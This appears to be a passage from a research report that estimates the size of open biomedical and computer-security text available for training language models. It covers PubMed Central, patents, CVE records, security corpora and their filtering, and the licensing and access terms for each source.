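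The largest body of medical writing is not open. *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a collection of hospital records with over 82 billion tokens, used to train the GatorTron model. The records came from a single health system, at the University of Florida, and cover about ten years. One hospital group's notes can therefore exceed the whole open research literature. Privacy rules keep such records from outsiders, but a hospital that wants to train a model on its own notes may have much more text than any public estimate suggests.

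Open text contains very little of this kind of writing. Touchent and colleagues used a classifier to sort the 133 million paragraphs in their copy of the Open Access Subset, and found about 2 million that describe individual patients' cases. At the average paragraph length, those would be around 0.6 billion tokens. Open conversations between doctors and patients are even scarcer, at least in English. MedDialog, one of the better-known sets, has 44.5 million tokens in English and 660 million in Chinese, according to Li and colleagues.

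The open supply is also almost entirely in English. Touchent and colleagues report that about 98% of their articles are in English, so the figures here are nearly irrelevant to someone adapting a model to French or Hindi medicine.

### US patents

US patent documents are in the public domain, and the Common Pile has 17.0 million of them after filtering. They take up 661 GB, or 157 billion tokens, about three times as much as the Open Access Subset. Most are about machines, electronics, materials and other subjects outside biomedicine.

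Kandpal and colleagues do not break the patents down by subject. The nearest figure is from *Europe PMC*, a paper describing the European counterpart to PubMed Central, which held 4,229,297 abstracts of life-science patents in 2014. That would be a quarter of the US collection, but those patents are international, and inventors often file in several countries, so many of them may have no separate US document. A quarter is therefore best read as an upper limit on the life-science share of the US patents.

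The working assumption that 10% of the patents are biomedical gives 1.7 million documents and 16 billion tokens. A 5% share would give 8 billion tokens, and a 25% share about 39 billion. Because each percentage point adds 1.6 billion tokens, sorting even a few thousand patents by their official subject codes would improve this estimate more than further work on any other source.

Duplication lowers the figure again. The collection includes both granted patents and published applications, and an application often has nearly the same description as the patent that follows from it. The two usually differ in their claims, the part that defines what the inventor owns, so a strict test for duplicates could easily keep both. If every life-science patent had a matching application, removing the duplicates would cut the 16 billion tokens to about 8 billion. The estimate here is the midpoint, 12 billion,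 with a range of 4 to 39 billion.

New patents add little text each year. Even if the US patent office published a million documents annually, 10% of them would contain less than a billion tokens.

Patents overlap with journal articles much less than preprints do, because lawyers rewrite the science in a different form. But that form includes a lot of repeated standard phrasing and descriptions of many variations that nobody has tried, so a model may well learn less biology from a billion tokens of patents than from a billion tokens of papers.

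### Text made from databases

Seo and colleagues' main corpus, TheBioCollection, has 52.6 billion tokens from public databases of small molecules, proteins, genomic sequences, cells and biological pathways. It therefore doesn't belong in the total for full-text articles, which it would nearly double.

To build it, the team first turned database records into written descriptions. They ran standard software on many of the records to calculate further properties and described those in words too. They linked records from different databases, so the text about a protein might also mention the compounds that bind to it and the pathways it takes part in. They also made questions whose answers a program can check, including 12 million records on protein binding, counted before they removed those that were too long.

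Much of this text consists of strings of letters that stand for molecules, proteins or DNA, so the usual four bytes per token for ordinary prose does not apply. A tokenizer that handles these strings better could reduce the token count without removing any information. The text also repeats facts by design. The same binding measurement can appear in a description of the protein, in a description of the compound and again in a question, and removing identical records leaves all three in place.

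The size of such a corpus is also partly a choice, because a programmer can calculate ten more properties for every molecule and add billions of tokens in a week. The number of journal articles from 2019, by contrast, is fixed. The 52.6 billion figure measures how much text the team decided to generate from the databases, not how much people have written about biology.

The corpus is still useful. Seo and colleagues found the clearest gains on tasks that involve sequences and structures, which articles rarely include in full, so an assessor should list the corpus separately from the literature. The team also used 54 billion tokens of papers and preprints, but these are not part of the 52.6 billion and mostly duplicate the sources already counted here.

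### The total after overlap

The last column of the table below excludes text that a source shares with those above it. For example, about 7.4 million papers have open full text, so their PubMed abstracts add nothing new. The other 21.3 million abstracts contain about 7 billion tokens.

| Source | Records (millions) | Mean tokens | Tokens before overlap (billions) | Yearly growth (billions) | Added to the total (billions, with range) |
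|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central Open Access Subset | 6.4 | 8,300 | 53 | 5 | 53 (44–72) |
| Author manuscripts outside the subset | 0.6 | 8,300 | 5 | not known | 5 (3–9) |
| Open-access papers outside PubMed Central | 0.44 | 8,300 | 4 | not known | 4 (3–6) |
| PubMed abstracts | 28.7 | 310 | 9 | 0.4 | 7 (6–8) |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 0.58 | 8,900 | 5 | about 0.5 | 3 (0–5) |
| Books, guidelines and protocols | under 0.2 | varies | 1 | small | 1 (0–2) |
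| **Research literature** | | | **77** | **about 6** | **73 (56–102)** |
| Life-science patents | 1.7 | 9,200 | 16 | under 1 | 12 (4–39) |
| **With patents** | | | **93** | **6–7** | **85 (60–141)** |

The ends of the ranges would be right only if all the errors were in the same direction. That is a reasonable assumption for article length but unlikely for the rest, so the true figure for the literature is probably well within 56 to 102 billion.

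GAP-Replay provides a rough check. Without its replay text, it had 47.7 billion tokens in August 2023. Almost three years of growth at 6 billion a year would bring it to about 65 billion. Author manuscripts and preprints, which are not among its listed sources, would add another 8 billion, again giving 73 billion. Both calculations use the same article length, so their agreement supports the number of articles more than the number of tokens.

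The total would be smaller if we counted only articles that permit any reuse, because the figure in the first row would fall to 41 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicates more strictly or filtering for quality would also reduce the total.

A large group could train on all of this text in a few weeks. Hernández Cano and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model at 40,200 tokens per second on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, which are older than the H100. At that speed, one pass over 73 billion tokens would take three weeks, and a year's new literature would take less than two days. A laboratory with a single H100 would need about 100 days to train an eight-billion-parameter model once on the same 73 billion tokens.

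## How much open security text there is

As of late 2026, there are about 13 billion unique tokens of open security text, less than a fifth as much as the open biomedical literature. This estimate is much rougher than the biomedical one, and anything from 4 to 30 billion is defensible. Almost all of the text is on ordinary web pages. The databases people in the field would name first, such as the public lists of software flaws, together hold well under 1 billion tokens.

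Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as security text. The National Library of Medicine selects the journals and papers in its archives, so a biomedical count can start from its lists. Nobody keeps a similar list for computer security, so each team that builds a corpus has to decide what to include.

### Vulnerability records

When someone discloses a software flaw, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a numbered public entry that briefly describes the flaw and the products it affects. The US National Vulnerability Database republishes these records with severity scores and other details.

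The total number of CVE records differs between sites. TridentStack's *CVE statistics & trends*, a vendor's page, listed 417,636 at the start of November 2026, while a University of Bamberg teaching site showed 351,656, apparently in late July. Updated to 5 December with the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the vendor's total would be about 438,000 and the university's about 416,000.

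The lists are growing fast. Epoch AI counts 47,801 new records in 2025 and 109,348 in 2026 up to 5 December. The monthly figure rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval ending at 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). At November's pace, the 2026 total will be about 124,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who attributes most of the new records to people using AI to search for flaws.

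But vulnerability records are short. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small Spanish-language security model trained partly on 87,998 of them, which came to 11.4 million tokens, or about 130 each. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a set of training corpora from the security company Trend Micro, reports 175 tokens per entry. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), which presents an openly documented security model, reports 310 tokens each from 194,134 records. The RedSage figure is probably higher than Santillana's because the team kept more of each record. The difference in tokenizers would normally have the opposite effect, since Santillana's has a smaller vocabulary and would produce more tokens from the same text.

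At 130 to 310 tokens each, the 416,000 to 438,000 records total 54 to 136 million tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model could train on all of them in less than five hours on a single H100. A full year at November's pace would add 27 to 64 million tokens, fewer than the Open Access Subset of PubMed Central gains in a week.

The number of CVE records also differs from the number of distinct flaws. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) reports that VulnDB, a commercial database, tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025, when more than 48,000 CVE records appeared. Some of the growth in CVE records reflects changes in who reports what. According to Epoch AI, the Linux project began issuing its own records in 2024 and has since assigned them to thousands of bug fixes backported to older versions.

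Jericho says VulnDB also covers more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE number. At the same length per entry, they would add 15 to 36 million tokens. None of these corrections makes vulnerability records a large source.

### Exploit archives, write-ups and malware reports

Exploit archives collect code and notes that demonstrate known flaws. Write-ups explain how someone solved a security exercise, often in a contest, and malware reports describe how a piece of hostile software behaves. Nobody seems to publish a token count for any of these as a whole, so an estimate has to start from the samples in training corpora:

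| Kind of text | Corpus | Records | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit entries | Santillana's own database | 27,121 | 120 |
| Exploit entries, translated | Santillana | 2,385 | 550 |
| Contest write-ups | RedSage | 596 | 18,500 |
| Malware entries | Primus | 7,301 | 190 |
| Threat reports | Primus | 11,317 | 80 |
| Malware knowledge bases | Santillana | 300 | 2,300 |
| Security blogs and news | Primus | 2,946 | 3,300 |

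Document lengths vary widely. A "report" of 80 tokens is only a few sentences long, so those entries must be summaries. A full report on a company's blog is probably closer to 3,300 tokens, the average for a blog or news item. The write-ups, at 18,500 tokens, are longer than most scientific papers, perhaps because authors paste in long stretches of program output.

Exploit entries, write-ups and full malware reports on the public web might hold about 0.56 billion tokens, two thirds of it in the write-ups. This estimate assumes 50,000 exploit entries of 550 tokens, 20,000 write-ups of 18,500 tokens and 50,000 malware reports of 3,300 tokens. The document counts are guesses, and the true total could easily be 0.2 or 1.5 billion. Reaching even 1 billion tokens from write-ups alone would take 54,000 of them at the length in the sample. A web crawl would also find much of this text, so it mostly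 doesn't add to the web-filtered corpora below.

### Curated corpora

Several teams have gathered security text from named sources, and none has found very much:

| Corpus | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Largest parts (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Seed | 28,637 | 150 | Command-line guides (79), offensive techniques and write-ups (38) |
| Primus-Seed | 674,848 | 191 | Vulnerability entries (98), security companies' websites (66) |
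| RedSage's extra dump | 459,473 | 700 | Computing tutorials (319), internet standards (203) |

About three quarters of the extra dump is general computing tutorials and the documents that define internet protocols. These are useful background for a security model, but most are not about security. Without them, RedSage's two curated sets shrink from 850 million tokens to about 330 million.

Even that figure may be too high. RedSage-Seed includes 5,335 pages from a collection of command-line cheat sheets. These pages average 11,200 tokens, and the longest has 543,000, although a cheat sheet is normally a page or less. They make up 40% of RedSage-Seed, so a conversion fault or heavy repetition in them could have inflated the whole corpus.

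The corpora also overlap. Suryanto and colleagues included part of Primus-Seed in their dump. That part has 68.2 million tokens, which matches the combined size of the company websites and MITRE pages in Primus. MITRE is a nonprofit that maintains public catalogues of attack methods and software weaknesses. Both corpora contain exactly 6,636 Wikipedia articles on security, so the two teams almost certainly used the same list. The articles come to 9.6 million tokens in Primus and 15.3 million in RedSage, which shows how much converting a page to text can change its token count.

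Without those parts and the vulnerability entries, Primus-Seed adds only about 15 million tokens of blogs, books and threat intelligence. Extending RedSage's 194,134 vulnerability records to today's full list would add about 70 million more. The curated total is then between 0.35 and 0.42 billion tokens, depending on whether the cheat sheets are included.

Other collections are of similar size. *SecureBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Cisco model for searching and classifying security documents, lists a curated seed corpus of 257 million tokens. The corpus of an older model, CySecBERT, is usually put at 528 million tokens, but accounts of how many documents it contains vary widely. Santillana gives 670,000, while Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, gives 4.3 million. Those counts imply averages of about 790 and 120 tokens per document,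 so the two sources probably define "document" differently. The 528 million figure is useful mainly as a sign that several years of careful collecting have not changed the order of magnitude of these collections.

### Web-filtered corpora

Teams have turned to the web to reach billions of tokens. Primus and RedSage both filtered FineWeb, a cleaned version of the public web archive Common Crawl, with a classifier trained to recognise security text. The Cisco team that built Foundation-Sec-8B ran its own crawl instead.

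| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | What else is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Primus-FineWeb | 2.57 | Unrelated pages that passed the filter |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 | Extra copies of favoured documents |
| CyberFineWeb, from RedSage | 11.7 | General text for replay, and unrelated pages |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 13.6 | An older corpus of 1.07 billion tokens, and probably unrelated pages |

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to score each page from 0 to 1, using Primus-Seed as examples of security text and ten times as many random FineWeb pages as examples of other text. To choose a cut-off, they used GPT-4o to classify 50 pages from each range of scores. It classified more than 60% of the pages scoring above 0.003 as security text, but fewer than half of those scoring below. They set the cut-off at 0.003, which selected 15.3 billion tokens.

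Most of that was duplicate text. FineWeb was deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times. Removing near-duplicates left 2.57 billion tokens, a sixth of the original. A much stricter cut-off of 0.9 would have left 0.23 billion, about one-eleventh as much.

The RedSage paper lists Primus at 2.57 billion tokens in a table and 2.75 billion in the text. The larger figure probably includes the curated set, whose 191 million tokens would bring the total to 2.76 billion, but it could also be a typo that swaps two digits.

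Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco avoided FineWeb because its filters can discard useful security text. Vulnerability descriptions are full of product names, abbreviations and code, so language-detection software often fails to identify them as English. The team found that FineWeb's language threshold would exclude such descriptions. In the team's tests, other common quality filters also dropped pages from the CVE and MITRE databases. Any count based on FineWeb therefore misses some relevant text, though the missing records are small.

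Cisco's total of 5.1 billion tokens also apparently includes repeated text, because the team added extra copies of documents about attackers' methods after removing duplicates. Cisco has not released the corpus, so outsiders cannot count the copies or measure its overlap with the FineWeb corpora.

SecureBERT 2.0 has the largest total, with 13.6 billion text tokens. About 12.2 billion came from web pages that Aghaei and colleagues selected with keywords and small classifiers. They removed near-duplicates but do not say what share of the selected pages was about security.

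### How CyberFineWeb went from 17.2 trillion tokens to 11.7 billion

The RedSage team has documented its filtering in more detail than most, which makes it possible to see where the numbers come from:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of FineWeb's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, 2013–2024 | 24.5 billion | 17.2 trillion | 100% |
| Flagged as security | 125 million | 89.8 billion | 0.52% |
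| After adding general text and removing duplicates | 52 million | 46.8 billion | 0.27% |
| Used for training | 13 million | 11.7 billion | 0.07% |

The paper's text gives the flagged share as 0.77%, but its table gives 0.52%, which matches the token counts.

In the last step, the team divided the corpus into 20 chunks by date and trained on only the latest five to control the cost. This left about 35 billion tokens unused, so RedSage's training was compute-bound by the definition used here. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on all 46.8 billion tokens would have taken roughly 1,560 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, four times as many as training on the quarter that the team used.

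### What 93.8% precision means for rare text

On a validation set of about 2,460 texts, 93.8% of the texts that the RedSage classifier flagged as security text were security text (its precision), and it flagged 90.2% of all the security texts in the set (its recall). Its overall accuracy was 97.3%. The precision figure does not establish that 93.8% of the 89.8 billion flagged tokens are security text.

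Precision depends on how common the category is. Suppose a classifier catches every security text and wrongly flags 1 in 100 unrelated texts. If half of 10,000 texts are about security, it flags 5,050 texts, 50 of them wrongly, for a precision of 99%. If only 50 of the 10,000 are about security, the same classifier flags about 150 texts, about 100 of them wrongly, and its precision falls to 33%.

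Security texts made up about 17% of the validation set, based on the classifier's published accuracy (97.3%), precision (93.8%) and recall (90.2%). If p is the share of security texts, the classifier correctly flagged 0.902p of the set and missed 0.098p. At 93.8% precision, it also wrongly flagged about 0.060p. These errors total 0.158p, which must equal the overall error rate of 2.7%, so p is about 0.17. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the unrelated texts.

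On the web, that rate is impossible. With 24.5 billion documents, it would produce about 300 million false alarms, yet the classifier flagged only 125 million documents in total. It must have made fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages than on the validation set, presumably because recipes and hotel listings are easy to rule out. How many fewer is the important question:

| False alarms per 10,000 unrelated pages | False alarms in FineWeb (millions) | Precision among the 125 million flagged |
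|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 94% |
| 10 | 25 | 80% |
| 25 | 61 | 51% |
| 40 | 98 | 22% |

For the 93.8% to hold on the web, the false-alarm rate there would have to be about 40 times lower than in validation. This is possible, but the paper doesn't test it. Having someone who knows the field read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged pages would settle the question much better than a larger validation set.

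Primus gives some reason for doubt. Its classifier selected 15.3 billion tokens from FineWeb before removing duplicates, at a cut-off where barely half the pages were about security. The RedSage classifier selected almost six times as much from a similar version of the same source. A broader definition of security could explain part of the difference, because RedSage took its training examples from forum posts and papers with security-related tags, while Primus used vulnerability entries and security companies' websites. For example, a forum thread about choosing a password manager might count as security for RedSage but not for Primus.

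A loose definition of security text can make a corpus much larger. In Santillana's Spanish corpus, a 65-keyword filter selected 53,590 Spanish Wikipedia articles (82 million tokens), while the encyclopaedia's own security categories supplied only 947 articles (2.2 million tokens). Kassianik and colleagues tried a list of about 800 keywords, but found so many false positives that they trained a classifier instead.

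### Why the 46.8 billion is not all security text

Before removing duplicates, the RedSage team added general educational text for replay, equal to 30% of the security text. This added about 27 billion tokens to the 89.8 billion tokens of security text, for a mixture of about 117 billion. Removing duplicates left 46.8 billion. The paper reports this as a 47.9% cut, but that figure compares the final total with the security text alone. Compared with the full mixture, the cut was about 60%.

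The amount of security text left depends on how the duplicates were split between security and general text. If both kinds shrank by the same proportion, 36 billion tokens of text flagged as security would remain, and 11 billion of general text. But the general text probably shrank less. For each of the 20 chunks, the team drew about 1.3 billion tokens at random from a pool of 100 billion, so only about an eighth of the tokens drawn would repeat an earlier draw. If the pool itself contained few duplicates, nearly 24 billion general tokens would have survived, leaving 23 billion flagged as security.

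There is some evidence for the lower figure. Primus used a similar duplicate search, with the same number of hashes, on security pages from the same web collection and removed 83% of the tokens. At that rate, RedSage's 89.8 billion tokens would fall to about 15 billion. Document lengths also support the lower figure. Removing duplicates barely changed the average length in Primus but raised it from about 720 tokens to 900 in RedSage, as would happen if longer general documents made up a large part of what remained.

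The same correction applies to the 11.7 billion tokens used for training. Between 3 and 6 billion of them are probably general text, so training may have used only 6 to 9 billion tokens that the classifier had flagged, and fewer that were about security. Published comparisons of corpus size put RedSage ahead of Foundation-Sec-8B, but its lead could be quite small once the general text is excluded.

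### An estimate for the open web

If 23 billion unique tokens were flagged and about half were relevant, FineWeb would contain about 12 billion tokens of security text. SecureBERT 2.0 used a similar amount of web text, 12.2 billion tokens, but this is only weak support for the estimate because nobody has reported the precision of the filter used to select that text either.

A reasonable range is 3 to 30 billion tokens. The low end uses a narrow definition like the one behind Primus and adds a little for text that FineWeb's filters discard. The high end assumes that duplicates were equally common in both kinds of text and that about 80% of the flagged pages were relevant. Adding just under 1 billion tokens from the named sources to the web figure gives the total of about 13 billion, although the web figure already includes some of that text.

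The web estimate covers crawls only up to December 2024. Suryanto and colleagues found that the share of security text in FineWeb rose steadily over the years, so the supply is probably somewhat larger now. Better sampling would improve the estimate more than newer crawls would, because two years of growth affect it much less than whether a filter's precision is 50% or 90%.

Training an eight-billion-parameter model for one pass over 13 billion tokens would take about 430 hours on a single H100. For the full range of 4 to 30 billion tokens, it would take 130 to 1,000 hours. The upper figure is about six weeks on one chip, so a group with a few dozen chips could train on all of the text in a day or two.

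### Code, binaries and records of people at work

Most of these corpora are prose, but much of what security specialists work with is not. SecureBERT 2.0's corpus includes 53 million tokens of code, less than half a percent of the total. Only 2.1 million of those are in its collection of vulnerable code samples, and most of the rest are in dialogues.

It is hard to say how much more code should count as security text. TridentStack lists a fix for 149,596 vulnerabilities. At 1,000 tokens of changed and surrounding code per fix, that would be about 150 million tokens, more than the vulnerability records themselves, but many of the fixes are in closed products whose code is not public. Understanding a fix can also require the rest of the program, but counting whole programs would bring in most public software and far exceed any estimate for prose.

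Binaries, the compiled form in which most programs are distributed, raise a similar problem. Standard tools can turn a binary into assembly code, a readable list of the processor's instructions. Yu and colleagues note that most earlier continued pretraining in security used data of this kind instead of ordinary language. The amount of assembly code depends mainly on how much someone decides to generate, as with the text that Seo and colleagues made from biology databases.

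Records of people doing security work are scarcer in public and may be more valuable. They show which commands someone tried, what those commands returned and how the person recovered from mistakes, details that finished articles usually omit. Mayoral-Vilches describes 230,935 session logs from people using an AI tool for security tasks. The logs, collected over 14 months, contain 26 million user prompts and take up 18 terabytes. Alias Robotics, which develops the tool, shares them only with partner organisations and selected customers.

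At four bytes per token, 18 terabytes would be 4.5 trillion tokens, but the file size is not a good measure of how much text the collection contains. It averages almost 700 kilobytes per prompt, far more than anyone types, and probably includes the same conversation saved many times. If each prompt and its result contained 500 tokens of new text, the collection would have 13 billion tokens, about as much as all the open security text on the web and in the named databases.

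Mayoral-Vilches argues that a shortage of such records, not the ability of base models, limits security models. His company has an interest in that conclusion, and much of the text in the logs must come from the AI models that people were directing. Still, as with hospital notes in medicine, one organisation's private records might rival the field's open text.

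## Which of this text can be obtained, and on what terms

Text can be public in at least four senses: free to read, downloadable in bulk, licensed for reuse, or already packaged as a dataset. The estimates of 73 billion tokens for the biomedical literature and 13 billion for security are based mostly on what can be downloaded in bulk, so they include text that some groups have no licence to use and leave out a lot that anyone can read.

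Text can meet any of these tests without meeting the others. Millions of PubMed Central articles are free to read, but the library forbids downloading them in bulk. FineWeb, the web collection used to build several security corpora, is packaged for easy download, but few of its pages have a licence for reuse. FineWeb's own open licence, as Kandpal and colleagues point out, covers the collection and not its documents.

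The table applies the four tests to the main sources. It also includes OpenAlex, an index of research papers that keeps copies of many of them.

| Source | Free to read | Bulk download | Licensed for reuse | Already packaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central Open Access Subset | Yes | Yes, through named services | Yes, but terms vary by article | In part, by outside groups |
| Author manuscripts in PubMed Central | Yes | Yes, through the same services | Text mining and fair use | Not since August 2026 |
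| Other PubMed Central articles | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
| PubMed abstracts | Yes | Yes | Unclear, as publishers may own them | Yes |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints | Yes | Yes, for text mining | The author chooses | Yes |
| US patents | Yes | Yes | Public domain | Yes |
| Vulnerability databases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security pages on the web | Yes | Depends on the site | Rarely | Yes, in web-crawl datasets |
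| OpenAlex PDFs | Mostly | Yes, but the full archive costs money | Varies, and the records are unreliable | Yes |
| Paywalled papers | No | By contract or legal exemption | No | Only in unauthorised libraries |

### PubMed Central's rules and licence classes

About 7 million of PubMed Central's 11.8 million articles are available in bulk, including author manuscripts. The archive prohibits systematic downloading from its main site because publishers' copyright still covers many of the articles there. The *PMC Copyright Notice* warns that some journals use "open access" for articles that are free to read but remain under ordinary copyright.

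The rules also allow automated downloading only through four named services, even for openly licensed articles. According to the MSK Library, which serves a New York cancer centre, PubMed Central's systems detect heavy downloading from the main site and block the range of network addresses responsible. This could cut off a researcher's colleagues too, so hospitals and universities have good reason to comply.

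PubMed Central sorts the Open Access Subset into three licence classes, based mainly on the standard Creative Commons (CC) licences:

- commercial use allowed: CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC BY-ND
- non-commercial use only: CC BY-NC, CC BY-NC-SA and CC BY-NC-ND
- other: a custom licence, or no Creative Commons licence that software can read

The commercial class is slightly broader than what Kandpal and colleagues count as openly licensed because it includes CC BY-ND articles, which a company may copy and sell but not distribute in altered form. They excluded these articles, along with all the non-commercial ones. If 4.9 million of the subset's 6.4 million articles meet their stricter test, the rest contain about 12 billion of its 53 billion tokens.

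How these conditions apply to training is not settled. A university that trains a model for its own research can plausibly rely on a non-commercial licence, but its position is weaker if it then publishes the weights and a company uses them. Under a no-derivatives licence, it is unclear whether a model trained on an article counts as an altered version of it. A cautious company might exclude the 12 billion tokens.

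By default, people may mine the text of author manuscripts and use them in ways consistent with fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. PubMed Central's *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services* describes all the manuscripts it distributes as available for commercial reuse, whatever their licence. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "commercial reuse" mainly means text mining by companies, so the terms for about 5 billion tokens are unclear.

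The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires the accepted manuscripts of papers it funds to be public in PubMed Central as soon as the journal publishes the paper. This applies to manuscripts accepted from 1 July 2025. The previous policy also required a deposit but allowed a delay of up to 12 months, so the new one mostly makes text available up to a year earlier. If NIH funds about 100,000 papers a year, the one-time gain is at most 0.8 billion tokens, about two months' growth of the Open Access Subset. The policy does not put a Creative Commons licence on the manuscripts, so it helps text mining more than redistribution.

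### The change of August 2026

Until August 2026, anyone could download PubMed Central's open articles in packages, each containing the text of many papers. *Changes to PMC Article Dataset Distribution Services Coming in 2026* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) announced in February that these packages would be removed. In March, the National Library of Medicine moved the old files to a new address, deliberately breaking people's software so that users would notice. It removed the last of the files in the week of 24 August.

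Each article is now a separate set of files on an Amazon cloud service. Access is free and needs no account. The library said it made the change to improve reliability and speed, and to let users pick only the files they want. The change hardly hinders bulk downloading, since retrieving all 7 million articles would take about 19 hours at 100 articles a second.

The change of service makes corpora harder to compare. The old service kept commercial and non-commercial articles in separate directories, while the new one records the licence in the metadata of each article version, so a team that ignores the metadata will mix the two. Some articles have two versions because the library holds both the author's manuscript and the journal's copy. Articles can also be removed without notice. The library keeps each daily inventory for only 30 days, so a team that wants its count to be checkable has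 to save the inventory it used.

Older copies remain in circulation. The Data Rescue Project's *PubMed Central Open Datasets (PMC OA Subset)* lists one that volunteers archived in March 2025. An article withdrawn from the official service can therefore still be available to people who might train on it.

Europe PMC, the European counterpart to PubMed Central, also has articles that can be read online but not downloaded in bulk. In *Missing full-text XML for PMC9810470 in FTP and S3 open-access dumps* (James I., 2026), a user on its developer forum asked why an article on the website was missing from the bulk files, and was told that legal agreements allow some articles only to be viewed. In another thread, *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)* (2026), Stühmer asked whether each downloadable article had to be checked individually, and was told that all of them were free to mine under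 CC BY or CC0, but that users were responsible for complying with copyright. Checking each article is still safer, because PubMed Central's own subset includes non-commercial licences.

### Preprints and patents

bioRxiv (2020) offers the full text of its preprints in bulk for text and data mining, and *An XML Repository of All medRxiv Articles is Now Available* (bioRxiv, 2021) announced the same for medRxiv. The person downloading pays for the data transfer.

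Authors who post a preprint on bioRxiv consent to text mining, whichever reuse terms they choose. Infra Finder, a directory of research services, lists the options as several Creative Commons licences, CC0 or no reuse at all. Many authors consented to mining with search engines in mind, and it is debatable whether that consent covers training a language model. In an old count, Himmelstein found that 75% of bioRxiv preprints forbade commercial use. The share may have changed a lot since, partly because funders now often require licences that allow reuse.

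Since January 2026, bioRxiv has also let authors change the licence on a preprint up to two years old without submitting a new version, so that they can meet their funders' rules (bioRxiv, 2026). A corpus built last year may therefore list outdated licences, most of which are probably stricter than the current ones.

US patents meet all four tests. Kandpal and colleagues took their patent text from a ready-made dataset published by Google. Life-science patents, estimated at 12 billion tokens, are therefore the easiest large block of biomedical text for a company to use.

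### Vulnerability databases and the scare over CVE funding

Vulnerability records have very permissive terms. The perpetual, irrevocable licence for CVE records, reproduced in SPDX's *Common Vulnerability Enumeration ToU License*, lets anyone copy, adapt and distribute them, provided each copy includes MITRE's copyright notice and the licence. Under the CVE Program's *Terms of Use*, everyone who submits a record grants matching rights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology treats the contents of its National Vulnerability Database as public domain and provides interfaces for automated retrieval.

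The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, which runs it under a government contract, confirmed that the money would stop the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract overnight by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CISA later blamed a contract administration problem and denied that funds had run short.

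The danger of another CVE funding crisis seems to have passed. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that the contract has been renegotiated without the looming expiry date, and that sources believe the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. By June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, had reported a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into law.

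Even a shutdown would have made little text unavailable. CPO Magazine (2025) reports that the existing records would have stayed on GitHub, and nobody could have revoked the licence on copies already made. Only new records would have been lost, and they add very little text.

NIST used to try to add severity scores, product lists and other details to every CVE record. In April 2026 it began doing so only for the records it considers most important, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It still lists every record (NIST, 2026). It added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, its highest total, but the same number would be only about a third of the 124,000 expected this year. This is a small loss for training because scores and product lists contain little prose.

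CISA has meanwhile turned to the quality of the records. Security specialists were sceptical of its September plan, partly because the agency had not released the baseline measurements behind it, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

### Web pages and blocked crawlers

Almost all open security text is on ordinary web pages, whose owners have rarely licensed it for reuse. Kandpal and colleagues looked for exceptions by searching 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with an open Creative Commons marker. Many of the markers applied only to a picture on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those whose entire content had a Creative Commons licence. Some technical discussion does have clear terms, such as the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, which use CC BY-SA.

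Kandpal and colleagues note that site owners began blocking AI crawlers much more often from mid-2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that new restrictions covered about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and over 28% of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources.

If 28% of security text were on such sites, a crawler that respected the restrictions would miss over 3 billion of the estimated 12 billion tokens. This would affect only new crawls. FineWeb already has pages from crawls up to December 2024, and blocking a crawler today does not remove them. Sites usually block crawlers with a request in a file, which a crawler can ignore, although some sites now add technical defences.

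Sites may block crawlers to limit traffic as well as to protect copyright. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) describes crawlers so aggressive that they disrupt scholarly repositories, and Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* (2025) cites open-source projects that get up to 97% of their traffic from AI companies' bots. Repositories can't easily block all crawlers, though, because most readers find their papers through search engines. Authors Alliance concludes that a repository without strong barriers generally permits AI training by default.

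### Why the Common Pile excluded OpenAlex

OpenAlex holds about 60 million papers from all fields (250 terabytes), according to its *Full-text PDFs*, and 43 million of them also exist as structured text. At 8,300 tokens each, the figure used for biomedical articles, the papers would total about 500 billion tokens. If a fifth were biomedical, which is a guess, that share would contain about 100 billion tokens. This is more than the whole open literature, although the two overlap heavily.

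Getting the full OpenAlex archive requires paying in practice. A free account allows about 1,000 files a day, and at that rate the full set would take 164 years to download. OpenAlex offers direct access to the complete archive under its pricing plans and expects the download to take one to two weeks.

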